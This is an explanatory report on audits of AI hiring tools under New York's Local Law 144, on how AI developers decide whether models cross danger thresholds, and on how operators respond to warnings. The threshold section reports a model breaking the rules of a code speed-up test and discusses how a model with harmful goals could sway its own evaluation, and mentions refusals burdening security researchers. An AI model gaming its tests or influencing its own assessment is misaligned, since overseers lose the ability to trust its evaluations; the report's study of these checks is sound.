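Some tools give each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median for the whole sample. This can hide a large disparity. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio for women is 0.82. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of those are men, women are interviewed at a third of the men's rate. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) calls the median unrealistic because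 employers set their own cut-offs.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and DCWP confirms that a bad result does not oblige the employer to do anything. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has complied and, as far as this law is concerned, may keep using the tool. Federal agencies, by contrast, have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law.

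Other laws may still apply. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to recognise claims based on discriminatory effect without intent, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. The federal government, meanwhile, was telling its own agencies to give such claims low priority. A published 0.70 could therefore help a rejected applicant to sue, which gives an employer a reason to prefer no audit.

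### The choices left open

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. Under the city's definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* sets it out, a tool substantially assists if its output is the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or one the employer uses to override other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can buy the same software and correctly disagree about whether the law covers it, because coverage depends on how much weight a recruiter gives the score. Each employer judges this for itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge its judgement.

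Lobbying helped to produce this definition. Groves and colleagues read the 46 comments that DCWP received in the last round of consultation. Civil society groups frequently asked DCWP to drop "substantially assist" because employers could use the phrase to exempt themselves, but DCWP kept it, as industry had asked.

The law also requires the auditor to be independent. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, but it excludes anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The guidance does not mention the audit fee. Even an auditor who owns no shares in her client could lose next year's contract by writing a harsh report.

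Auditors have even more freedom over data. They are supposed to use records of how the tool has treated real applicants, but these can come from several employers that hired for different jobs. If auditors think there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead. DCWP has not defined what makes an audit statistically significant or what test data should look like. It says it left test data open to allow flexibility and let best practices develop.

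Finally, the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2024), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, compared this threshold with the 2020 census. Women of two or more races make up 1.83% of New Yorkers and men of two or more races 1.57%, together almost 235,000 people. If a company's applicants resembled the city's population, its auditor could omit both groups. The auditor's difficulty is real, since a ratio based on three applicants means little, but the smallest minorities can disappear from the audit altogether. (Both authors work for Eticas, which sells bias-auditing software, so they have a commercial interest in more demanding rules.)

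### How auditors filled the gaps

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked within the audit regime or knew it well. They had sent 42 invitations, and some firms with published audits declined, so the more careful auditors may be over-represented. Gerchick and colleagues studied the audits themselves. DCWP keeps no public register of audits, so they spent hundreds of hours searching websites. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job.

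Whether a tool counts often depended on legal advice. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they negotiated with their clients' lawyers about whether a system was in scope, and one described clients who began by asking whether an audit was worth the money. A lawyer would weigh a small risk of a fine against a public record of possible discrimination, so it is not surprising that few audits appeared. Groves and colleagues found 19, five of them from vendors that had no duty to publish one. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report puts the share using applicant-tracking software above 98%. Much of that software may fall outside the law. Because employers decide whether they are covered, a missing audit does not prove that anyone broke the law. Wright and colleagues (2024) coined the term "null compliance" for this problem.

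Where an audit went ahead, the auditor had to negotiate for data. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often holds the records and may refuse to share them, sometimes citing a non-disclosure agreement. One auditor described having to be aggressive with a vendor to get enough data. Clients also resisted, and the same auditor compared their reaction to the stages of grief, starting with the claim that they must have sent the wrong file. Another client had collected no data on sex and assumed that its applicants were half men and half women, like the national population. DCWP forbids auditors to use inferred characteristics, but interviewees told Groves and colleagues that auditors often guessed race and sex from names.

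An auditor who wanted to please a client could easily do so by choosing favourable data. One told the researchers that there is so little guidance on sampling that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The interviewees denied doing this. It would be hard to detect from a published summary because the summary need not include the underlying records.

Lawmakers wanted to know whether hiring software is biased, but the audits compare selection rates by race and sex, which auditors can measure. Nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues read covered only the categories the law requires and omitted age and disability. Some auditors who lacked real records used a random number generator to create applicants' scores, which produced the required ratio but no information about the tool. One vendor nevertheless claimed that its audit had ensured that its screening features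 were free of any bias.

Auditors borrowed from each other and from their own earlier work. One firm in the interview study used another firm's draft criteria and a general assurance standard from the accounting profession. Gerchick and colleagues could compare 13 reports across 2023 and 2024. Almost all kept the same auditor and the same type of data, and some seemed to reuse data from the same period. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits seem to share some underlying results. The law allows employers to pool their data, so this may be legitimate, but an applicant to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the audit concerns JetBlue. Three firms produced more than half of the reports, so their readings of the rule have probably become the usual ones.

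Copying did not make the audits uniform, even in their arithmetic. The law compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator. Suppose a tool selects both of the two Native Hawaiian applicants in a pool of 200, and the next most successful group has a selection rate of 40%. An auditor who uses the Native Hawaiians as the comparator gives the second group a ratio of 0.40, which is a severe disparity. An auditor who considers two applicants too few uses the second group as the comparator instead, which gives that group a ratio of 1.0, or no disparity, and the Native Hawaiians a ratio of 2.5.

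### What the published ratios mean

Wright and colleagues collected 13 audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits they examined contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings are compatible because an audit may report dozens of ratios, and a single ratio below 0.8 places it in the 53%. Vendors and critics could therefore each accurately quote the figure that supports their case.

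Missing data makes both figures less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several of them the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If the tool selected s of the n known members of a group, and x applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies between

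s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all. If the example with 28 of 100 women selected also had 50 applicants of unknown sex, the women's rate could be anywhere from 19% to 52%. With the men's rate kept at 40%, as in the researchers' method, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.47 to 1.30, compared with 0.70 when the unknown applicants are left out.

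Under this method, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers concede that the unknown applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The 28% figure seems closer to what an applicant should believe, although people who decline to state their race may differ from those who state it.

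### What the city checked

DCWP had the power to correct weak audits, but Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the time they published in 2025. In a review published that December, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff made test calls to see how the city handled complaints and rechecked 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one case of non-compliance among the 32, and the Comptroller found 17 potential cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) from the compliance website RiskTemplate.

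If those 17 cases involved 17 different companies, the two reviewers disagreed about at least 16 of the 32 companies. The Comptroller's cases were only potential violations, and his staff could not always tell whether the rule covered a tool either. Still, that much disagreement suggests that DCWP either looked much less closely or read the rule much more generously.

DCWP also relied on complaints, which the law makes difficult to file. The department asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants would not have received a notice about the tool if their employer had wrongly decided that the law did not apply.

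Enforcement may improve. DCWP promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a blog post from DCI Consulting, one of the three busiest auditors under the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and has become more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains, so an employer there cannot comply merely by publishing figures that show such an effect.

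### Four sociological explanations

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that organisations shape the meaning of the laws that govern them. American civil rights statutes banned discrimination without defining it closely. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as signs of compliance. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence of compliance, sometimes without asking whether they worked.

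Much of Edelman's theory fits New York. Companies lobbied for the definition, then applied it to themselves, and vendors advertised the resulting audits as proof of fairness. But the theory also predicts that the authorities will come to accept the companies' version. DCWP's light reviews suggest this is happening, although the Comptroller rejected those reviews. No court seems yet to have treated one of these audits as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. If courts begin to do so, an audit based on random numbers could protect an employer against discrimination claims from the applicants the audit was supposed to help.

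In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described auditing as a ritual that reassures people. He argued that auditors tend to check whatever an organisation has made checkable, especially its own systems of control, and that an audit gives comfort even when it reveals little about the underlying work. The random-number audits fit this description very well. The theory explains less well why half the audits published a ratio below 0.8, since an audit meant to reassure people should produce better numbers. Some audits also changed behaviour. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that the law had prompted clients to think about responsible AI and to document their systems. Most employers, however, never carried out an audit.

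In 1981, engineers on the space shuttle programme found that hot gas had eroded a rubber seal in a booster rocket, which the design was not supposed to allow. The shuttle had returned safely, so they analysed the damage, concluded that a margin of safety remained and kept flying. Further erosion came to seem normal. In January 1986 a seal failed on Challenger and seven astronauts died. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) argues that the engineers had mostly followed the rules, and that their shared idea of acceptable damage had shifted by small steps, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

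The New York evidence supports this explanation only weakly. Auditors do seem to tolerate departures from the rules. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used a tool, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date in 86% of audits. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But less than two years of audits cannot show whether standards slipped or were low from the beginning. The shuttle engineers also started from a clear norm of no erosion, whereas Local Law 144 never set an acceptable ratio to drift from.

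In *Trust and Technology* (2010), John Downer observed that the Federal Aviation Administration delegates much of the work of certifying new aircraft to the manufacturers' own engineers. He argued that it has little choice, because judging a new design takes knowledge that only the people who built it have, so the regulator ends up judging whether those people are trustworthy.

This explains part of DCWP's behaviour. An outsider cannot easily tell how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and only the vendor may know how the tool works. But dividing one selection rate by another takes no specialist knowledge, and neither does noticing that a report lacks a date. The Comptroller's staff found many more potential problems than DCWP did. For these tasks, DCWP seems to rely on employers and auditors more because of its resources and priorities than because it cannot get the knowledge it needs.

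Edelman's explanation fits best overall, mainly because the companies had the most influence over who had to comply. Better statistics would not have helped applicants if the employer had already decided that the law did not cover it.

### When shared practice works

Vague rules do not always end up meaning whatever the client wants. Financial auditors have to judge whether accounts are free of "material" misstatement, and although "material" is about as vague as "appropriate", the profession has made it workable. Auditors often start with a figure such as 5% of pre-tax profit and adjust it for the circumstances, and they record their reasons. They also need a licence. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the United States has banned auditors of listed companies from selling those clients certain other services, and a public board inspects their work.

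There is evidence that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that barred American inspectors. Auditors whom the board could inspect issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, though the countries may also have differed in other ways.

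An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested independence more directly. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for a random group of plants. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. It shows that independence makes auditors more honest, but because it concerned a numerical limit, it does not show that independence helps them interpret vague words.

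New York's auditors have almost none of these arrangements, and they disagree about whether they want them. Groves and colleagues found that some people prepared companies for audits, some carried out the audits, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that another auditor had done the work properly. Several combined these jobs. One said that working closely with clients improved their data and therefore the audit. Others thought that anyone who gives advice cannot be an independent auditor, and two rejected the title of auditor so that they could keep advising, which they found more lucrative. Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit, though DCWP's guidance excludes anyone who works for the employer.

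A company that has never recorded its applicants' sex or race needs help, but an auditor who designed the client's data system will later audit her own work. Separating advice from auditing, as financial regulators partly do, would let companies buy the two services from different firms. It would cost more, which matters if companies already doubt that an audit is worth the money.

Aviation is often cited as the model. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists three conditions for aviation audits: independent outside auditors, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and tests of the whole system when the possible fault is in the whole system. Downer's research calls the auditors' independence into question, since many of the people who check an aircraft for the regulator work for its manufacturer. The 2026 paper itself begins with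 the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people after Boeing had changed the control software without adequate review.

Flying is nevertheless very safe, perhaps partly for reasons outside the audits. Downer has argued in later work that manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from decades of flights, so they eventually discover bad judgements. Financial auditors also discover mistakes, though more slowly, when a company with clean accounts collapses. Auditors of hiring tools get much less feedback, because a company rarely learns that it rejected a good applicant, and the applicant rarely learns why. They could therefore agree on a poor method for years without any event revealing the problem.

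Regulators could create some of that feedback themselves. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators fully re-examine a small random sample of audited systems, running each tool with its developers and the auditor to check that the data was genuine. Gerchick and colleagues want every audit in a public register, where readers could at least see when two auditors had treated the same figures differently. Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, credits Local Law 144 with creating a standard test, so readers of such a register could compare audits done under that law.

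AI auditing in general has not yet developed a shared practice of this kind. Davis and colleagues reviewed 58 documents, found through a search in late 2024, on audits that look beyond the model to the system around it. Nearly two thirds proposed a way of auditing rather than applying an existing one, and together they contained more than 28 different approaches.

Readers of these evaluations often cannot judge the evaluators' independence either. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models, some by developers and some by outside organisations. Seventeen gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid, including all seven by the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. The scores measure only disclosure, so those evaluators may have been entirely independent.

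## How do AI developers decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold?

Several companies that build the most advanced AI models publish their own capability thresholds. A threshold describes something that a model might become able to do, such as help people make a biological weapon, and the company promises stronger safeguards once a model can do it. The company writes the threshold and also decides whether its own model has crossed it. If the company decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that decision costs it money.

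Tests can show whether a model has crossed some thresholds, but other thresholds describe abilities that no test fully covers. When Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one of its thresholds was the ability to do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Anthropic worries about this ability because AI that does AI research could speed up progress so much that existing methods of assessing risk stop working. Testing whether a model can do this job is much harder than testing whether it can repair a faulty program, because the job involves spending weeks on a loosely described problem and noticing when it is no longer worth solving.

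An earlier wording of the threshold gave tests a bigger role. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the October 2024 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the threshold with the added phrase "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Under that wording, strong results on the company's own tasks might have been enough for a model to cross the threshold.

### Tests that Opus 4.6 outgrew

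According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the technical document published with the model, specialist teams test the model and write a report, which another internal team criticises. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic designed its tests to show that a model had not crossed the threshold. A model that fails a short task any junior researcher can do cannot replace that researcher, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because the job includes many other tasks. Such tests stop being informative once a model passes them, and Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up using an experimental scaffold (software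 that gives a model tools and organises its work).

Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on a set of small research projects, against a cut-off of 0.6, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The test's designer had set the cut-off by judgement, so the number was less objective than it looked. Although the model passed tests for the higher threshold, it narrowly failed one for a lower threshold, solving an average of 21 out of 45 hard programming problems when Anthropic required half.

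### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic therefore based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Five gave answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted all five.

| Answer | At first | After the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
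| Unlikely within three months (under 50%) | 11 | 15 |
| Likely within three months, with improvements | 3 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 |
| Never answered the question directly | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic had reason to query these answers because some of the five had contradicted themselves, for example by expecting the model to replace a researcher while doubting that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The *Risk Report* then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

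METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that this was inaccurate. Anthropic had told it privately that one of the five "was clearly answering something different" and never answered the actual question. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR also criticises the selective follow-up, because employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had read only summaries of the conversations.

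Following up only with the people who answered yes is a problem even if nobody felt pressured. If several of them had misunderstood the question, some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misunderstood it too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. Anthropic could have asked all 16 to answer again with a clearer definition.

The form may have influenced people's answers. It was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and staff read at the start that their answers would help to rule ASL-4 in or out. ASL-4 is the safety level above the one that Anthropic applied to the model. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording a minor issue.

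The choice of respondents is harder to judge. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, while this one deliberately included staff in more ordinary roles. Anthropic reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but conceded that people need experience with a model to judge it. Heavy users may have been better able to answer the question, since it was about what the model could do with better tools.

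### What 16 answers of "under 50%" can show

METR's most important criticism concerns the options on the form. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which respondents would have chosen whether they thought the chance was 40% or one in a thousand. If all 16 respondents had thought it was 40%, the result would still have been a unanimous "unlikely".

Surveying more people would not have fixed this, because 1,600 employees who each put the probability at 40% would have ticked the same box. The answers also can't be treated as 16 separate experiments, since everyone was forecasting the same event. Even real experiments would have left considerable doubt. Suppose Anthropic had tried to replace 16 researchers with the model and failed every time. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 16 failures would be (1 − p)^16, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 17%.

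How low the probability needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose that extra safeguards cost C, and that leaving them out would cause an expected loss of L if the model has in fact crossed the threshold. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the safeguards are worth having if

p × L > C.

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of precautions, the precautions are worth having at any probability above 1%. An answer of "under 50%" would be enough to justify going without them only if the loss were at most twice their cost, which is hard to believe of a risk that Anthropic calls catastrophic.

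METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage. That would help, although people are not very good at judging how AI affects their work. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff overrate AI in the same way, their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 helps them are too high, and their doubts about it deserve more weight.

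### Why METR still agreed

METR accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But in its summary of the original review, METR (2026) writes that it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the *Risk Report* alone. It was persuaded by its own measurements of the model and by months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. This evidence is good, but it arrived after the release, so it could not have justified releasing the model.

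METR also questioned part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that the model could not replace junior researchers, so the risk from automated research of any kind was low. METR replied that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it, for instance if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research could serve as an early warning for fields such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

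Anthropic gave the reviewers unusual access. It shared the survey questions, details of the follow-up and some results of its internal monitoring, and let them question staff. In return, they signed a confidentiality agreement that allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither. Anthropic also allowed METR to disclose throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for this work, though developers give it free usage and access to their models. METR therefore has no fee that could sway it, unlike New York's hiring auditors, but it still needs developers' cooperation to do its next review.

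### Acting as if the model had crossed

Anthropic admitted that it was in a "gray zone" and took precautions. Its policy page explains that ruling out the threshold had come to require assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have needed a level of security that the model already had, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report on that risk anyway, and METR (2026) reviewed this report as well. The survey therefore made little difference to the safeguards on Opus 4.6, and mattered more as support for the later claim that the risk was very low.

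Developers can also give a model the stronger classification whenever they cannot rule out danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to have the weaker ASL-2 safeguards, rather than the stronger ASL-3 ones, only if it was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. In 2025 the company could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 protections against misuse for weapons, so it applied them, but it kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

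OpenAI has done the same with cyberattacks, for which its safety framework has a High and a Critical level. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

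Under this approach, developers add protection when they are in doubt, without claiming that a survey has settled the question. But it can burden legitimate users, such as security researchers whose requests the model refuses. It also works only if the stronger classification brings safeguards that reduce the danger.

Anthropic has sometimes avoided the question by comparing a new model with an earlier one. In May 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not go beyond Anthropic's most capable model, which the company had already assessed. This approach saves work and is sound if the earlier assessment was right, but it repeats any mistake in that assessment.

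### When the threshold changes

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6. The new threshold for AI research concerned AI that compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities, and described the change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy.

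The choice between those readings mattered because, in the February survey, the median estimate among Anthropic staff was that Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity by 100%, a doubling. On the second reading, that result would have suggested that the model was already at the threshold. The first reading is still more sensible for a policy about the pace of AI, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments, and people tend to overrate their productivity gains. But Anthropic chose between the readings after it had the survey results.

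Even the clearer version requires judgement. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes the test as a "sustained 2x acceleration", so someone has to decide how long the acceleration must last and estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Suppose that progress runs at 2.4 times its old pace. If extra computers and staff alone would have produced 1.1 times the old pace, AI has multiplied progress by about 2.2, and the model has crossed the threshold. With an estimate of 1.3 times instead, AI's contribution falls to about 1.8, which is below the threshold.

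Anthropic has so far judged that its models have not crossed the threshold. In July 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". In February it had seen a high probability that models could cross the threshold in the near future. The two statements may be consistent, since the February threshold concerned only entry-level researchers, but a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the change in which researchers it was compared with.

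The change to the biological weapons threshold is more troubling. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the threshold as it was previously worded.

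Anthropic says the new threshold better tracks the danger it is concerned about. That is plausible, because almost any good reference work "significantly helps" somebody. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the February rewrite, adds that the company had always been free to revise its commitments. A company that learns more about a risk should be able to correct a bad threshold, but it should also report whether its current models would have crossed the old one, so outsiders can see whether a model passed only because the wording changed.

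Anthropic did make such a comparison possible for one of its biology tests. Experts used Opus 4.6 to write a laboratory protocol, and graders counted the critical failures, out of a possible 18. An average below 4.5 was originally an important warning sign, but Anthropic lowered the threshold to 1.8, saying this better reflected the obstacles people face in a real laboratory. It published both thresholds and the result, 6.6, so readers can see that the change did not affect the conclusion.

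### AI models as raters

Developers increasingly use AI models for part of the assessment. Anthropic's staff, often under time pressure, relied on Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. The company acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use such work to influence its own assessment. It considered the risk small, partly because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

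Developers can also use a model to find things that people miss in thousands of pages of records. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its tests, the analysis showed that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in two parts of the code speed-up test. Staff had found the same fault in the previous model by reading the records themselves, so they had some reason to trust the analysis.

A rating is harder to check when it has no right answer. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The post discloses that Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Whether Claude led a project or only did most of the typing is a judgement, and a Claude model may share the blind spots of the one whose work it rates. For that reason, agreement among several copies of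 Claude would add little reassurance, as would agreement among assessors with the same training. Anthropic could test the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the projects without seeing Claude's answers.

### Whether a company's own experts should decide

There is a good case for asking staff when tests are saturated. Anthropic's employees had watched Opus 4.6 do real work, and they identified weaknesses that the tests no longer revealed. The model struggled to revise its plans when new information arrived, lost track of large bodies of code and missed simple solutions. An outsider with a few weeks' access would have found it hard to learn as much. The staff also seem to have been right about Opus 4.6, given what METR concluded from other evidence.

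The objection is that everyone involved, from the people who filled in the form to the chief executive who made the decision, worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Five of the 16 at first gave the answer that was inconvenient for the company, which suggests that staff felt free to answer honestly. The company's interest is more worrying at the next stage, when managers decided which answers to query and how to summarise them. Anthropic had not fixed in advance how many yes answers would mean that a model had crossed the threshold, and expected only that such a model would receive "many".

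Some of this would be easy to fix. An outside body could run the survey anonymously and ask everyone any follow-up questions. The company could publish beforehand what result would change its decision. The respondents would still be employees, but their managers would have less room to interpret the answers.

As a further check, Anthropic now aims under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to have credible independent parties review its risk reports. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and approve the company's choice of reviewer. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he urges the trustees to request one next time.

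## When do operators act on warnings?

METR's staff could take weeks over a single judgement about Opus 4.6, but an operator who receives a warning often has less than a minute and may already have dismissed a dozen similar ones that morning. For decades, safety engineers and psychologists have studied whether people in this position still look closely at the next warning, in settings such as factories, cars and hospitals. Researchers have recently begun to study the same question among programmers who supervise AI.

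### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a benefits agency handles 10,000 claims a year, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its fraud score flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 (hits) | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Honest | 495 (false alarms) | 9,405 (correct rejections) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

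The labels in brackets come from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the 1950s. Of the 585 flags, 90 are right, or about 15%, so a caseworker who opens a flagged claim will find an honest claimant more than five times out of six.

The system is nevertheless quite good at telling fraud from honesty. The theory measures this ability, called sensitivity or d′, as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

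where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For this score, d′ is 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9, and a system that guessed would have a d′ of 0. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, gave students an alarm with a slightly lower d′ of 2.6 to help them find faulty products, and 90% of its warnings were right. Half of the products in that experiment were faulty, whereas only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent. If the students' alarm had to look for something that rare, only about 8% of its warnings would be right.

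The agency could raise the threshold. If the scores of honest and fraudulent claimants follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags only 1% of honest claims would catch about 73 frauds and flag 99 honest people. About 42% of flags would be right, but the system would miss 27 frauds instead of 10. Ugarov et al. (2026) write in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* that designers have no guidance on where users would want the threshold, beyond an assumption that both kinds of error are equally bad.

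Designers of safety-critical systems usually set alarms to sound at the slightest deviation, because a missed fire can kill people while a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Wiczorek and Meyer call this the fail-safe approach. It is sensible for any one alarm, but an operator may have hundreds of them, each with a threshold set low for the same reason.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

Whether to investigate a flag depends on the same comparison of expected costs as whether to add safeguards to an AI model. If an investigation costs the agency C, stopping a real fraud saves it S and a share p of the flags is right, investigating them pays when

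p × S > C.

With 90 correct flags out of 585, following up every flag is worthwhile only if S is more than 6.5 times C. If an investigation costs €200, the agency loses money when the average fraud is worth less than €1,300. C should also include the harm to honest claimants who wait for their money, though an agency may well leave it out.

A caseworker can judge each flag on its merits, so a high override rate does not prove carelessness. For example, she may see at once that the system flagged a shared address because the claimant lives in a hostel. Overriding that flag spares the agency an investigation and the claimant a delay, which is largely what the agency employs her to do.

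After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or less often to all alarms, including true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to all alarms or none.

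Matching is hard to defend. A caseworker who matched would investigate 15% of the 585 flags, or about 90, and if she chose them at random she would find about 14 of the 90 frauds. But randomly chosen flags are all equally worth investigating, so she should investigate every flag if doing so is worth €200 each and none if it isn't. Matching makes sense only if she can pick out the more suspicious flags or has no time for the others.

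The evidence for the cry-wolf effect is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* tested imperfect warnings of road hazards and found that drivers ignored them at both high and low reliability. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often despite different rates of false alarms. People may follow a warning for reasons other than its past accuracy, such as how little they lose by braking.

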